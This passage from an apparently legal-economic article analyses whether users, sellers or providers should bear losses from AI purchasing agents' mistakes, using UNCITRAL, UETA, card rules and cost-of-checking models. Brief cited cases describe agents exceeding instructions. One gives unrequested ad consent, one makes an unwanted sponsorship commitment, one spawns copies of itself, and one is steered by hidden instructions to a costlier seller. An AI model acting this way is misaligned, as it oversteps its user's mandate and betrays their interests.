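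The article covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, as well as programming errors and outside interference. During drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user to refuse the contract or accept it only on fundamentally different terms, so an order for 41 boxes instead of 40 would hardly qualify.

The user can sometimes reject part of what the agent did. TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented, without asking, to the use of the user's data for personalized advertising. Under article 8, a user might keep the subscription and reject the consent, provided the website's operator should have known the user would not expect it.

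Whether a user could have expected an agent's action depends on how specifically the action is described. Users of a language-model agent can expect it to make some mistakes, but few can expect a specific one, such as an order for forty boxes of bearings on a particular Wednesday. UNCITRAL applies the test to the particular action, which helps the user. It also considers what the user was told about the system. A provider's warning that its agent makes mistakes could therefore count against the user, although UNCITRAL accepts that users may not understand such information well enough for it to be decisive. The parties can also agree to exclude the article, as a large supplier probably would.

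National laws may differ on when a user can escape an agent's mistake, even where they agree that an agent can make a contract. According to Kern's *From Code to Consent*, the prevailing opinion in Germany holds a buyer to an AI's order if the seller could take it as the buyer's binding declaration. The reasoning is that the buyer showed a general intention to make contracts by putting the AI to work. Kern warns that one country might treat an unexpected order as invalid while another does not let the buyer avoid it. A firm whose agent buys abroad might not find out which rule applies until it has a dispute.

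The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, published a more generous rule for consumers in May 2025. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when those actions deviate from reasonable expectations. The summary does not mention any requirement that the seller knew about the deviation. Unlike UNCITRAL's rule on attribution, article 22 can prevent an order from being attributed to the consumer because it was unexpected.

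A shop that receives an ordinary-looking order may then lose the sale because of a fault it could not have seen. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders when the European Law Institute presented the rules. One response is to make the assistant's supplier pay, and participants discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid such risks. But Tang also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions could hold back innovation. The rules are a model, so a legislature that used them could change this balance.

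One of the controls that article 6 lets suppliers choose is a screen where the consumer confirms the purchase. A consumer who has done so would find it hard to call the order unexpected.

Businesses can write a rule of this kind into their own contracts. In their working draft, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner distinguish merely "unwanted" actions from "unexpected" ones, and let a party escape only the unexpected ones. Some versions also require prompt notice. Another optional clause removes the protection from a party that used a system the contract did not allow. Choosing an approved system is a form of care, but a firm can do it once and never review an order.

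### The defenses that UETA left out

The idea that users should be able to disown an agent that goes wrong is as old as UETA. According to TinyFish, a preliminary working-group memorandum that the drafters received in 1999 accepted the basic rule that an agent's operations count as the user's acts, but would have kept defenses for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation".

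UETA contains no such list. This may be partly because the commissioners wanted a "minimalist" act. Gabriel (2000), who was on the drafting committee, wrote that the drafters meant to pattern UETA on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Kern observes that UNCITRAL did not consider the difference between deterministic and autonomous systems in that earlier text, and so did not address messages whose content nobody anticipated.

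Other rules can also apply to some of these cases. Section 9 already lets the user of a hijacked agent deny that the order was theirs, and the law of mistake can deal with some malfunctions. An agent's lack of authority could matter if courts followed Kerr's suggestion to borrow from the law of agency.

Unpredictable operation is the hardest of the four to classify. An agent can do something nobody foresaw without malfunctioning, and if the seller had no reason to notice, the law of mistake offers little help. UNCITRAL returned to the problem while preparing its later convention on electronic communications, where one approach was that a party should not bear the risk of messages its system generates in a way the party could not reasonably have anticipated. Article 8 builds on that approach but adds the condition about the other party's knowledge.

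A defense for unpredictable operation would have moved losses from users to sellers, giving users less reason to watch their agents. It would also have needed a narrow definition, because nobody can predict exactly what a language-model agent will do, and a broad defense might have excused almost any order the user later regretted.

### Care, expectation and the other side's knowledge

| Way out | User's care | User's expectation | Counterparty's knowledge or conduct |
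|---|---|---|---|
| UETA 10(1), agreed procedure | The user must have followed the procedure | Not relevant | The counterparty must have failed to follow it |
| UETA 10(2), slip on another party's system | Matters only after the error, through notice and return | Not relevant | The counterparty's software must have offered no chance to correct |
| Restatement, sections 153 and 154 | Carelessness rarely bars relief, but knowingly acting on limited knowledge can | The user must have held a mistaken belief | The counterparty must have had reason to know or caused the mistake, unless enforcement is unconscionable |
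| UNCITRAL Model Law, article 8 | Not a condition | The user could not reasonably have expected the action | The counterparty knew or should have known that |
| European Law Institute, article 22 | Not a condition in the institute's summary | The assistant deviated from reasonable expectations | Not a condition in the institute's summary |

Section 10(1) is the only provision that helps a user because of a check made before the harm was done, and the counterparty must have agreed to the procedure. For a business buyer, most of the other ways to escape a mistake depend on what the seller knew or should have known. That helps with the order for forty boxes if the supplier knows the firm well, but not when the agent orders the wrong part in a normal quantity from the usual supplier, because nothing about that order would look suspicious to the supplier. A purchasing firm with ten wrong orders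 a month should expect to be held to most of them.

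## The economic argument that binding the user produces care

A firm that has to go through with most of its agent's wrong orders has a financial reason to catch them first. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for running autonomous agents on blockchains, predicts that people who bear full liability for an agent "will maintain tight control to minimize liability exposure". It presents this as a drawback because tight control would limit what agents can do, but it would be a benefit for anyone who wants users to supervise their agents.

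The prediction rests on an argument from the economics of accident law. Applied to software agents, it runs as follows:

1. The user bears the whole loss from the agent's errors.
2. The user knows roughly how often the agent errs.
3. Checking the agent's work finds errors.
4. Checking does not worsen the user's legal position.
5. Therefore, the user will check exactly as much as is worthwhile.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the provider refunds the firm for wrong orders, the firm has less reason to look for them. A firm that believes its agent never errs won't check its work. If clerks miss the errors however hard they try, checking only adds to the firm's costs. And if a record of checks could be used as evidence against the firm, it may prefer not to keep one. The next sections test the premises about who bears the loss, whether checking finds errors and whether it can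 harm the user legally.

The conclusion is also more modest than it sounds, because the amount of checking that is worthwhile may be large, small or zero.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), starts with a person whose activity may injure others and who can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. If that person must pay for every accident, they will choose the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. In this simple case nobody else bears any cost, so that level is also best for society.

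The user of a software agent faces a similar choice. If *e* is the effort the user puts into checking, the user chooses *e* to minimize

*c*(*e*) + (1 − *d*(*e*)) × *p* × *L*

Here *c*(*e*) is the cost of checking, *d*(*e*) the detection rate, *p* the error rate and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. An unchecked order has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Checking removes a share *d*(*e*) of that loss.

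The user should add effort as long as another dollar of checking prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. (In symbols, if each further dollar catches fewer errors than the one before, the best effort is where *c*′(*e*) = *d*′(*e*) × *p* × *L*.) If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the best effort is zero.

The purchasing firm places 1,000 orders a month. If 1 percent are wrong and each error costs the firm $400, it expects to lose $4,000 a month if nobody checks. Checking every order, at $3 each, costs $3,000 a month.

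| What the firm does | Cost of checking | Loss from missed errors | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Checks everything, catches 80 percent | $3,000 | $800 | $3,800 |
| Checks everything, catches 75 percent | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Checks everything, catches 15 percent | $3,000 | $3,400 | $6,400 |

Checking everything pays only if the clerk catches more than 75 percent of the errors. If the clerk catches 80 percent, the checks save $3,200, which is $200 more than they cost. At 15 percent they save $600, and the firm loses $2,400 by checking.

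So a firm bound by a strict rule can be right not to check at all. If clerks catch 15 percent of the errors, a firm that accepts ten wrong orders a month is responding to the rule as the economic argument predicts. Forcing it to check would cost more than it saved.

A strict rule gives users less reason to check an agent as it becomes more accurate. If the error rate fell from 1 percent to half a percent, the expected loss on an order would be $2, and paying a clerk $3 to check it would not be worthwhile even if the clerk caught every error.

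The firm can also choose how thoroughly to check each order. Suppose a quick glance costs $1 and catches 40 percent of errors, while a full comparison with the original request costs $3 and catches 80 percent. If the expected loss without checking is $4 per order, the glance saves $1.60 and the full comparison saves $3.20, so either is better than not checking. But the full comparison costs $2 more than the glance and saves only $1.60 more, so the firm should choose the glance, knowing that it will miss 60 percent of errors.

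The firm can also check only the large orders, which are easy to pick out. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 orders would cost the firm $2,200 each if they were wrong, and the other 900 would cost $200 each. The expected loss is still $4,000 a month. Checking only the large orders costs $300, which pays off once the clerk catches about 14 percent of the errors in them. At an 80 percent detection rate, the firm saves $1,460 after paying for the checks, compared with $200 if it checks everything. The small orders are never worth a $3 check. Lio's practice of watching large contracts more closely than small purchases fits this calculation.

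Users can also put their effort into the software itself. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive whose AI tools set up the company's sales site, wrote its advertisements and handled customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the chief executive honored them and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. The executive bore the loss and then took care, as the argument predicts. But the executive may have honored the prices for business reasons, so the case is weak evidence of what a legal rule would do.

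### Strict and fault-based rules

Shavell shows that a strict rule and a fault-based rule can produce the same amount of care, even though the firm bears the loss under a strict rule however careful it was, while a fault-based rule would leave the loss with the seller if the firm had been careful enough.

If the clerk catches 80 percent of the errors and a court treats checking every order as reasonable care, a firm that checks pays $3,000 under the fault-based rule and leaves the remaining $800 of losses to its suppliers. A firm that doesn't check pays the full $4,000. Under the strict rule, a firm that checks pays $3,800 and one that doesn't pays $4,000, so the firm checks under either rule.

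A strict rule restrains use of the agent more than a fault-based rule does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains this with drivers and pedestrians. Under a fault-based rule, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they consider only their own benefit when deciding how much to drive. They may go out on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at risk. Under a strict rule, they pay for those accidents, so they drive only when a trip is worth that expected cost. Taxi companies under the strict rule would add the expected cost of accidents to their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

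In the purchasing example, each order the agent places costs $3 for the check and 80 cents for remaining errors. The firm pays the full $3.80 under a strict rule, but under a fault-based rule it pays only for the check and suppliers bear the other 80 cents. If the agent saves the firm $3.50 of staff time per order, that is 30 cents less than the total cost but 50 cents more than the cost of the check. The firm will therefore use the agent under the fault-based rule but not under the strict one.

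The difference is larger when checking doesn't work. If clerks catch only 15 percent of the errors, a court that knew this would have to accept that checking nothing is reasonable. The fault-based rule would then leave all $4,000 with the suppliers, and the firm could ignore the cost of its agent's errors. A strict rule would still give the firm a reason to use the agent for fewer orders or to buy a better one. A strict rule can therefore reduce losses even if it never leads anyone to review an order.

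A court could in theory treat excessive use of an agent as carelessness. Shavell doubts that courts could judge well how much of an activity is excessive, because they would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. Judges would have similar trouble deciding how many purchase orders a firm should leave to software.

Courts also have trouble seeing how much care someone took. Shavell notes that under a strict rule they need to know only the harm, while under a fault-based rule they must also work out the best level of care and compare it with what the person did. Courts can't observe some kinds of care, and Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A court can't make this part of its standard, so a fault-based rule gives drivers no reason to do it. A strict rule does, because drivers who look avoid accidents they would have to pay for.

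A clerk's attention, like the driver's glance, is hard to verify, because an approval looks the same whether or not the clerk read the order. Under a fault-based rule, a firm might do well to pay for a complete set of approvals and worry little about what the clerk notices. Under a strict rule, approvals save the firm nothing unless the clerk catches errors. This is a strong argument for strict rules if the aim is to avoid rubber-stamping.

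Better logs could narrow the gap. *Acting with AI* (2026) sets out a framework for harm by agents in which the main evidence is a timestamped record of what the user typed and what the agent did. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The court would examine the approvals and warnings in the log to decide whether the interface gave the user a real chance to verify the commitment. A log is less good at showing whether the user took that chance, though an approval one second after a long list of terms appeared would suggest that they didn't.

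Courts could also set the wrong standard of care. Suppose clerks catch only 15 percent of the errors, but a judge assumes that anyone who looks at a wrong order will notice it. The judge would then rule that a firm that doesn't check is careless. Other firms would spend $3,000 a month on checks to avoid bearing $4,000 of losses, although the checks prevent only $600 of them. Here a fault-based rule would produce more checking than a strict one, and most of it would be wasted.

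Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want both kinds of rule. They note that many legal rules depend on what a person intended, but AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a user might escape responsibility by pointing out that neither they nor the software meant any harm. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct, which apply regardless of what anyone intended. If an AI agent makes a contract, the user cannot object that they did not know what it was doing. If it harms someone, the user may be liable for supervising it carelessly. In general, people should not owe less care because they replaced a human agent with software.

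Their discussion of defamation shows how a duty to check could change over time. They argue that users must take reasonable steps to verify what a language model writes before publishing it. Once false statements are rare, however, users of some future models may reasonably rely on the output. The formula gives the same result, since checking is worth less as the error rate falls. But a court applying such a standard would have to know how often the particular model made that kind of mistake at the time.

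A fault-based rule may also give users the least legal reason to supervise agents when the agents are new and nobody yet knows how they fail. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), it is hard to hold users liable for negligence because they often cannot foresee what an agent will do, though this may change as the risks become better known. A strict rule applies whether or not the user could have foreseen what the agent did.

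For harm outside contracts, courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. If they keep it, strict liability will become harder to apply to AI agents as more people use them, even though the total harm may be growing.

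### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

People other than the user can also catch an agent's errors. A supplier might notice that an order is ten times the usual size, and the agent's provider might fix the fault that caused it. Many law and economics scholars would place the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, applies this idea to human agents who make contracts their principals don't want. In one example, a grocery store manager orders more fresh fruit than the owner wanted. The owner has to pay, and Rasmusen thinks this is right because the owner chose to have a manager order fruit and knew that some orders would be wrong. The owner can also select a capable manager, give detailed instructions, reward good work and check some of the negotiations. The seller could call the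 owner to confirm every order, but then there would be little point in having a manager.

The result changes when the error is obvious to the seller. Rasmusen describes a refrigerator on sale for $400. An agent offers $700 for slightly faster delivery, and the seller knows that the agent's principal would not pay $300 for the extra speed. The principal should not be bound, because the seller could see the mistake with almost no effort. If the agent had offered $450, the seller could not easily have spotted the mistake, and the principal should pay. Under the law of mistake and UNCITRAL's article 8, the result similarly depends on what the seller knew or should have known.

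Rasmusen concedes that no simple rule gets the best effort from both the principal and the seller. If the principal always pays, the seller has no reason to ask about a strange order. If the agent's mistakes always cancel the contract, the principal has no reason to prevent them. Splitting the loss gives each some reason to take care, but not enough. Businesses can usually replace a bad legal rule with a term in their contract, but here the agent that makes the mistakes also makes the contract. Firms that deal with each other regularly can get around this by having people negotiate a master agreement first.

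The idea of a single least-cost avoider is also a simplification. Shavell points out that it assumes either party could prevent the accident entirely by taking a fixed amount of care. A single party can rarely prevent all of an agent's errors this way. The firm's clerk may catch some and the supplier's staff others, while the provider may be able to prevent many by changing the software.

This analysis is most likely to leave out the provider. In accident law, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a party that could reduce a harm but never has to pay for it will invest too little in preventing it. A person who approves an agent's last step may be liable for an error while the designer of the faulty memory system behind it is not. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers developers whose software prevents users from seeing what its sub-agents (agents that the first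 one starts) are doing. A user's failure to step in is then a foreseeable result of the design. Binding such a user can't produce review, because the user has nothing to examine, but it might lead them to choose another product.

Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, asks a closely related question: when does making a principal pay for an agent's wrongs reduce them? Much depends on how easily the principal can observe the agent's precautions. A principal who can see them can give instructions and dismiss an agent who ignores them. A principal who sees only whether a loss occurred has to rely on bonuses and penalties, and penalties have little effect on an agent with no money. Spot inspections and audits give the principal partial information about the agent's precautions.

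Sykes was writing about people and companies. Software has no money to lose, so the firm can't motivate it with a penalty, but its logs may make its actions easy to observe. The clerk is harder to supervise, because the firm can't easily tell how closely the clerk reads those logs. The strict rule puts the $4,000 loss on the firm, while a clerk on an hourly wage loses nothing by missing an error. For the rule to work, the firm has to give the clerk some of its incentive to catch errors.

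Sykes also lists cases where the threat of liability hardly changes how careful people are. Sometimes precautions cost more than they save, whatever the liability rule. Sometimes the stakes are too small to be worth thinking about, as may be true for a shopper whose agent buys gloves. The third case is momentary carelessness, which Sykes considered much more important than the first. A clerk who misses a wrong part number late in the afternoon hasn't weighed the effort of checking against the expected loss, so a larger loss for the firm may not make the clerk more alert.

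Even if a legislature rejected the argument that binding users makes them careful, it could keep the rule on grounds of fairness. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that agency law lets people act through others but also ensures that they do not escape the consequences of that choice. On this view, it is fair for a firm that enjoys the savings from its agent to bear the cost of the agent's errors, even if the firm never checks an order.

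### What users can know about error rates

The purchasing firm needs to estimate its agent's error rate to decide whether to check the orders. If its clerk catches 80 percent of the errors, checking every order is worthwhile when more than about 0.94 percent of them are wrong. The agent's actual error rate is 1 percent, so the firm would have to measure it very precisely to know whether it exceeded that threshold.

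A month of orders isn't enough for that. Even if the firm could identify every wrong order, the number would vary by chance. With a true error rate of 1 percent, the firm would find between 4 and 16 wrong orders in about 19 months out of 20. Two firms with equally accurate agents might find 6 and 14, and reach opposite conclusions about whether checking was worth the money. Counting for a year would give a better estimate, but only if the agent stayed the same. A provider may replace the underlying model several times in that period, and each new version may make different mistakes.

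The premise requires the user to know the error rate only roughly, because a wrong decision near the break-even point costs little. If the true rate were 0.9 percent and the firm checked everything anyway, it would lose only $120 a month. Missing a large change would cost far more. If an update raised the error rate to 5 percent, the firm's expected losses would rise to $20,000 a month, and checking every order would prevent $16,000 of that.

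A firm can look out for such a jump without checking everything. Suppose it has a clerk check 100 randomly chosen orders a month, at a cost of $300. If 5 percent of orders are wrong and the clerk catches 80 percent of the errors, the chance of finding none is under 2 percent. If the clerk catches only 15 percent, that chance rises to almost half. So a firm that uses its own checks to measure its agent's accuracy needs those checks to catch errors reliably.

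Some errors are easy to notice later. The firm finds out that a part is wrong when someone opens the box, and a strict rule gives it a reason to count such errors. It may never notice others, such as paying 8 percent too much or accepting a poor warranty, and may then underestimate both the error rate and its losses.

It can also be unclear which system the error rate belongs to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a "single" agent is often many running copies based on several models. In their fictional example, a user taps "Yes" to improve a slow internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. The user is at best vaguely aware of what these copies and models do. If one of the models changed, the product's error rate could change even though its name and screen stayed the same.

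Users may also hesitate to pay for measurements that could soon be worthless. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models users who invest in describing their preferences and monitoring an agent on a particular platform. If the platform can later shut the agent out, users invest less from the start. Frequent updates could have a similar effect, because a firm that has spent months measuring one version may have to start again with the next.

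A household is much less able than the purchasing firm to estimate its agent's error rate. If an agent makes 50 purchases a year with a 1 percent error rate, its user has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no errors that year and could easily conclude that the agent doesn't make any. The user would have to rely on the provider or an outside tester for an estimate, and a published average may not apply to the kinds of things they buy.

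Misjudging risk affects how much people use a product and how much care its seller takes, as well as how much they check. In Shavell's example, diners bear their own losses from food poisoning. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. If they know the average risk but can't tell one restaurant from another, restaurants take too little care, because one that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. The same could happen when users bear the losses from their agents' errors. If they can't tell an accurate agent from an average one, a provider gains little by making its agent more accurate.

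## Who ends up paying for the agent's error

At an 80 percent detection rate, the purchasing firm's monthly checks cost $3,000 and prevent $3,200 of losses. They save the firm money only because it bears those losses. If it could pass half of every loss on to someone else, checking would save it only $1,600, so it would stop, even though continuing would prevent $3,200 of losses overall.

A much smaller refund would have the same effect, because checking every order pays only if the firm bears at least about 94 percent of the loss. But the firm would keep checking the 100 largest orders until others bore more than about 83 percent of the loss, because those checks cost $300 and prevent $1,760 in losses.

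### Refunds and card disputes

Whether users get their money back can depend on how the agent paid. Credit cards usually protect American consumers best. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, a payment is unauthorized only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that exceeded its instructions arguably still had such authority, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin. But cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The card issuer investigates and credits the account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Goodwin warns that shoppers who dislike what the agent chose have an incentive to report a delivery problem instead.

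Regulation E, which covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' bank accounts, gives consumers less protection. Goodwin reads it as presuming that consumers who give an agent their credentials have authorized its payments, even those they did not intend. In an example from FBT Gibbons, another law firm, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The payment may not count as unauthorized, because the shopper gave the agent access to the account. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) is more cautious, because the official interpretation concerns cards lent to people such as relatives or coworkers, and regulators have not said whether software counts.

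Businesses have less protection than households, so they come closer to bearing the whole loss. State law generally holds a firm to a wire payment to a supplier, even one nobody authorized, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Anyone whose agent pays in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) also comes closer to bearing the whole loss. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, settles such payments instantly and gives buyers no right to reverse them.

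The October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). But Visa did not create a dispute procedure to go with this rule, so a cardholder who admits that the agent placed the order and complains about the item still goes through the ordinary process for consumer disputes. The merchant loses such a dispute unless it can show that the order matched the user's instructions and the product listing.

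TinyFish notes that Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no code for agents' purchases. (A chargeback reverses a card payment, usually at the merchant's expense.) In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, a piece for the payment processor Worldpay, Suresh concludes that the industry has no clear answer for who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction. So Visa's rule may make less difference to who pays than its wording suggests, depending on how banks apply it.

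American Express's planned cover for registered agents' errors is more generous. According to *The next generation of commerce*, the company will pay the full cost of a purchase that differs from what the cardholder asked for, if the agent sent it a record of the request that the cardholder authenticated. The cardholder must first start a return if one is possible. The company may refuse claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" product.

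Cardholders with this protection would have little reason to check a purchase before it goes through. They would still have to notice if the wrong gloves arrived, and would do better to give the agent a size and a maximum price than to ask for "something nice". The protection could lead to clearer instructions as well as less review.

### Users who cannot pay

Some users escape part of the loss because they can't afford to pay all of it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. For this person, owing $100,000 is no worse than owing $30,000, so they take too little care. Someone with few enough assets takes none.

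Suppose a small firm with $20,000 uses an agent to manage customers' databases. Each job carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will destroy records worth $200,000. The expected harm is $200 per job, but the firm can lose only its $20,000, so its expected loss is $20. Reviewing each job would take $18 worth of the owner's effort and catch 80 percent of the errors. That would prevent $160 of expected harm but save the firm only $16, so under a strict rule the owner won't do it.

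A fault-based rule could change the owner's decision. If a court accepts the review as reasonable care, an owner who reviews owes nothing even if the agent destroys the records, so $18 of effort saves the firm the full $20. Shavell shows more generally that people with limited assets may take proper care under a fault-based rule when they would not under a strict one. But this result depends on care taking effort rather than money. When care costs money, as when a firm pays a clerk, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under the strict rule.

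A user's inability to pay matters less for ordinary purchases, because sellers can ask for payment before they ship. It matters more when a supplier delivers on credit, or when an agent harms someone who never dealt with the user.

### Insurance

Insurance can pass the loss to someone with more money, but it can also make users less careful. In Shavell's analysis, whether it does depends on what insurers can observe. If they can easily verify a safety device, they can charge less to customers who install it. They find it harder to judge how well an electric utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant, so a fully insured utility has less reason to train them well. Similarly, an insurer could verify that a firm has set a spending cap for its agent, but could not easily tell how closely a clerk reads the agent's orders. Insurance might therefore encourage firms to set limits and collect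 approvals while leaving them less reason to pay for careful review.

The users who most need insurance may also not want it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses they could never have paid anyway. Legislatures can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that this may shut out people with few assets. Compulsory insurance also makes people less careful when insurers cannot observe how much care they take.

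Some insurers have begun to stop covering these risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A user whose policy contains such an exclusion has more reason to prevent an agent from injuring people or damaging their property. The exclusion makes little difference to the order for the wrong bearings, because general liability insurance covers claims by other people and not a firm's own bad purchases.

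### The clerk's share

The employer pays for an error that its clerk approves. It could give the clerk a stake in that loss by paying a bonus for each error the clerk catches.

In the example, checking everything gains the firm $200 a month after the clerk's wages, and the clerk catches eight errors. The firm could therefore pay the clerk at most $25 for each error caught before it would do better not to check at all. That would make the clerk's stake in an error at most one-sixteenth of the firm's.

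The firm could pay a much larger bonus for errors caught in the 100 largest orders. Checking those orders gains the firm $1,460 a month, and the clerk catches fewer than one error a month on average, so the firm would be no worse off paying up to $1,825 per error caught. But a clerk might go months without seeing an error, and might doubt that the next order was worth reading closely.

### When the seller gains from the mistake

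The firm can also have too much reason to check, because part of its loss may be the supplier's gain. Suppose the firm's agent orders the wrong bearings for $1,000. The firm can resell them for $600, so it loses $400. The bearings cost the supplier $850 to make and deliver, so the supplier earns an extra $150. Together the two companies are only $250 worse off.

| Each month, if clerks catch 80 percent of errors | The firm | Its suppliers | Together |
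|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of preventing eight wrong orders | +$3,200 | −$1,200 | +$2,000 |
| Cost of checking 1,000 orders | −$3,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Net effect | +$200 | −$1,200 | −$1,000 |

The firm will check every order because it gains $200 a month by doing so. But the firm and its suppliers together spend $3,000 to prevent $2,000 of losses. The result would be different if the supplier had no spare stock and had to turn away a customer who needed the bearings. The supplier would then gain little from the mistaken order, and that gain would offset very little of the firm's loss.

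Errors in price are the extreme case. If the agent buys the right part but pays $400 too much, the supplier gains the $400 the firm loses. The firm would still pay a clerk to catch the error. But such transfers can be wasteful in the long run, because suppliers might spend money finding and exploiting agents that bargain badly. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, expect that bargaining between agents over prices could lead companies to waste money strengthening their bargaining positions.

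In principle, a rule could correct the firm's incentive by letting it keep the bearings and pay the supplier's cost of $850 instead of the full price. The firm would then lose $250, the same as the two companies' combined loss. But a court would have to find out what the bearings cost the supplier, which would be expensive for one box.

So a firm that gets a partial refund can still have enough reason to check. If the supplier refunded $150 of the $400, the firm's incentive would be about right, but with a larger refund it would check too little.

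### The seller's reason to ask

The supplier in this example earns $150 if it ships the wrong bearings without asking. If it spends $2 on a call to the firm and learns that the order was a mistake, it loses the sale and the $2. The supplier therefore has a reason not to ask, whereas Rasmusen's seller merely had no reason to ask about a strange order if the buyer always paid. A supplier that wants to keep the firm as a customer may call anyway.

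Chargebacks give merchants the opposite incentive. A merchant that loses a dispute over an agent's purchase loses the revenue and pays a fee, and too many disputes can bring penalties from the card networks. Suresh suggests that merchants could require a person to confirm an agent's order above a set spending threshold. Such a check could stop a mistaken order for forty boxes.

Merchants may also respond in ways that don't catch errors. Chargeflow, which sells merchants a service for fighting chargebacks, advises them to keep records of what the user authorized. These records help a merchant win a dispute, but the wrong goods have already shipped by then. Merchants that cannot prove authorization may block agents with their existing fraud controls, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts. Blocking an agent stops its correct orders as well as its mistaken ones.

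Goodwin observes that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of authorization disputes to the company that runs the agent, while small ones often lack the bargaining power. A company that accepted such a contract would have a reason to prevent errors, even if no user could have demanded such terms.

### What providers' terms leave to the user

Disclaimers in providers' terms can be very broad. Anthropic's terms for Claude, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, include the sentence "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." "Actions" here means steps the service takes on a user's behalf. The sentence makes no exception for actions the user did not ask for.

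Retailers and banks have written similar terms for their customers' agents. In March 2026 Target changed its terms to cover a shopping agent built on Google's Gemini. If a customer authorizes the agent to act, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reported. The terms contain no guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). PromptArmor quotes wording from the bank Chase that holds customers responsible for an agent's errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it".

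Contracts for business customers are not much better. Barry, in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, found that every major provider disclaims the accuracy of its output and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the purchasing firm paid $200 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $2,400 under such a cap, which is less than it expects to lose in one month without checks.

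These terms do the most damage where the provider is the least-cost avoider. Suppose 100 firms like the purchasing firm use the same agent and together lose $400,000 a month to wrong orders. If they all check every order, they spend $300,000 to prevent $320,000 of losses, a net gain of $20,000. The provider could instead halve the error rate by spending $100,000 a month on better testing. That would prevent $200,000 of losses, a net gain of $100,000, and the firms could stop checking. But a provider that pays for none of the losses will spend the money only if better testing brings in enough extra revenue.

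### Who else steers the agent

The companies that design, build and market AI agents also influence what those agents do for users. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls these companies "shadow principals", since a principal in agency law is the person an agent acts for. Lee argues that their influence is persistent and extensive even as the agent supposedly acts for the user, though their control is incomplete and users can't easily see it. Agency law has no good way to deal with companies in this position. Lee would adapt existing tools, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the duty of loyalty as an example.

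That duty would matter most where the provider earns money from the user's choices. A developer could give a shopping agent hidden instructions to favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller.

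A careful user might approve this purchase because the item is right and the price is within the limit. To catch the problem, the user would have to search for other offers, which is the work the agent was supposed to do. Making the user bear the $25 loss gives them a reason to check the purchase, but the approval screen doesn't show the other offers they would need for comparison.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a provider that makes sellers pay for listings or prefers its own goods may already violate American antitrust or consumer protection law. The European Commission proposed a more direct rule on November 11, 2026, in its Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, article 26 would require a provider that has a conflict of interest, or is paid for proposing a contract, to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had told the agent to buy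 without asking. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text.

### Claims against the provider

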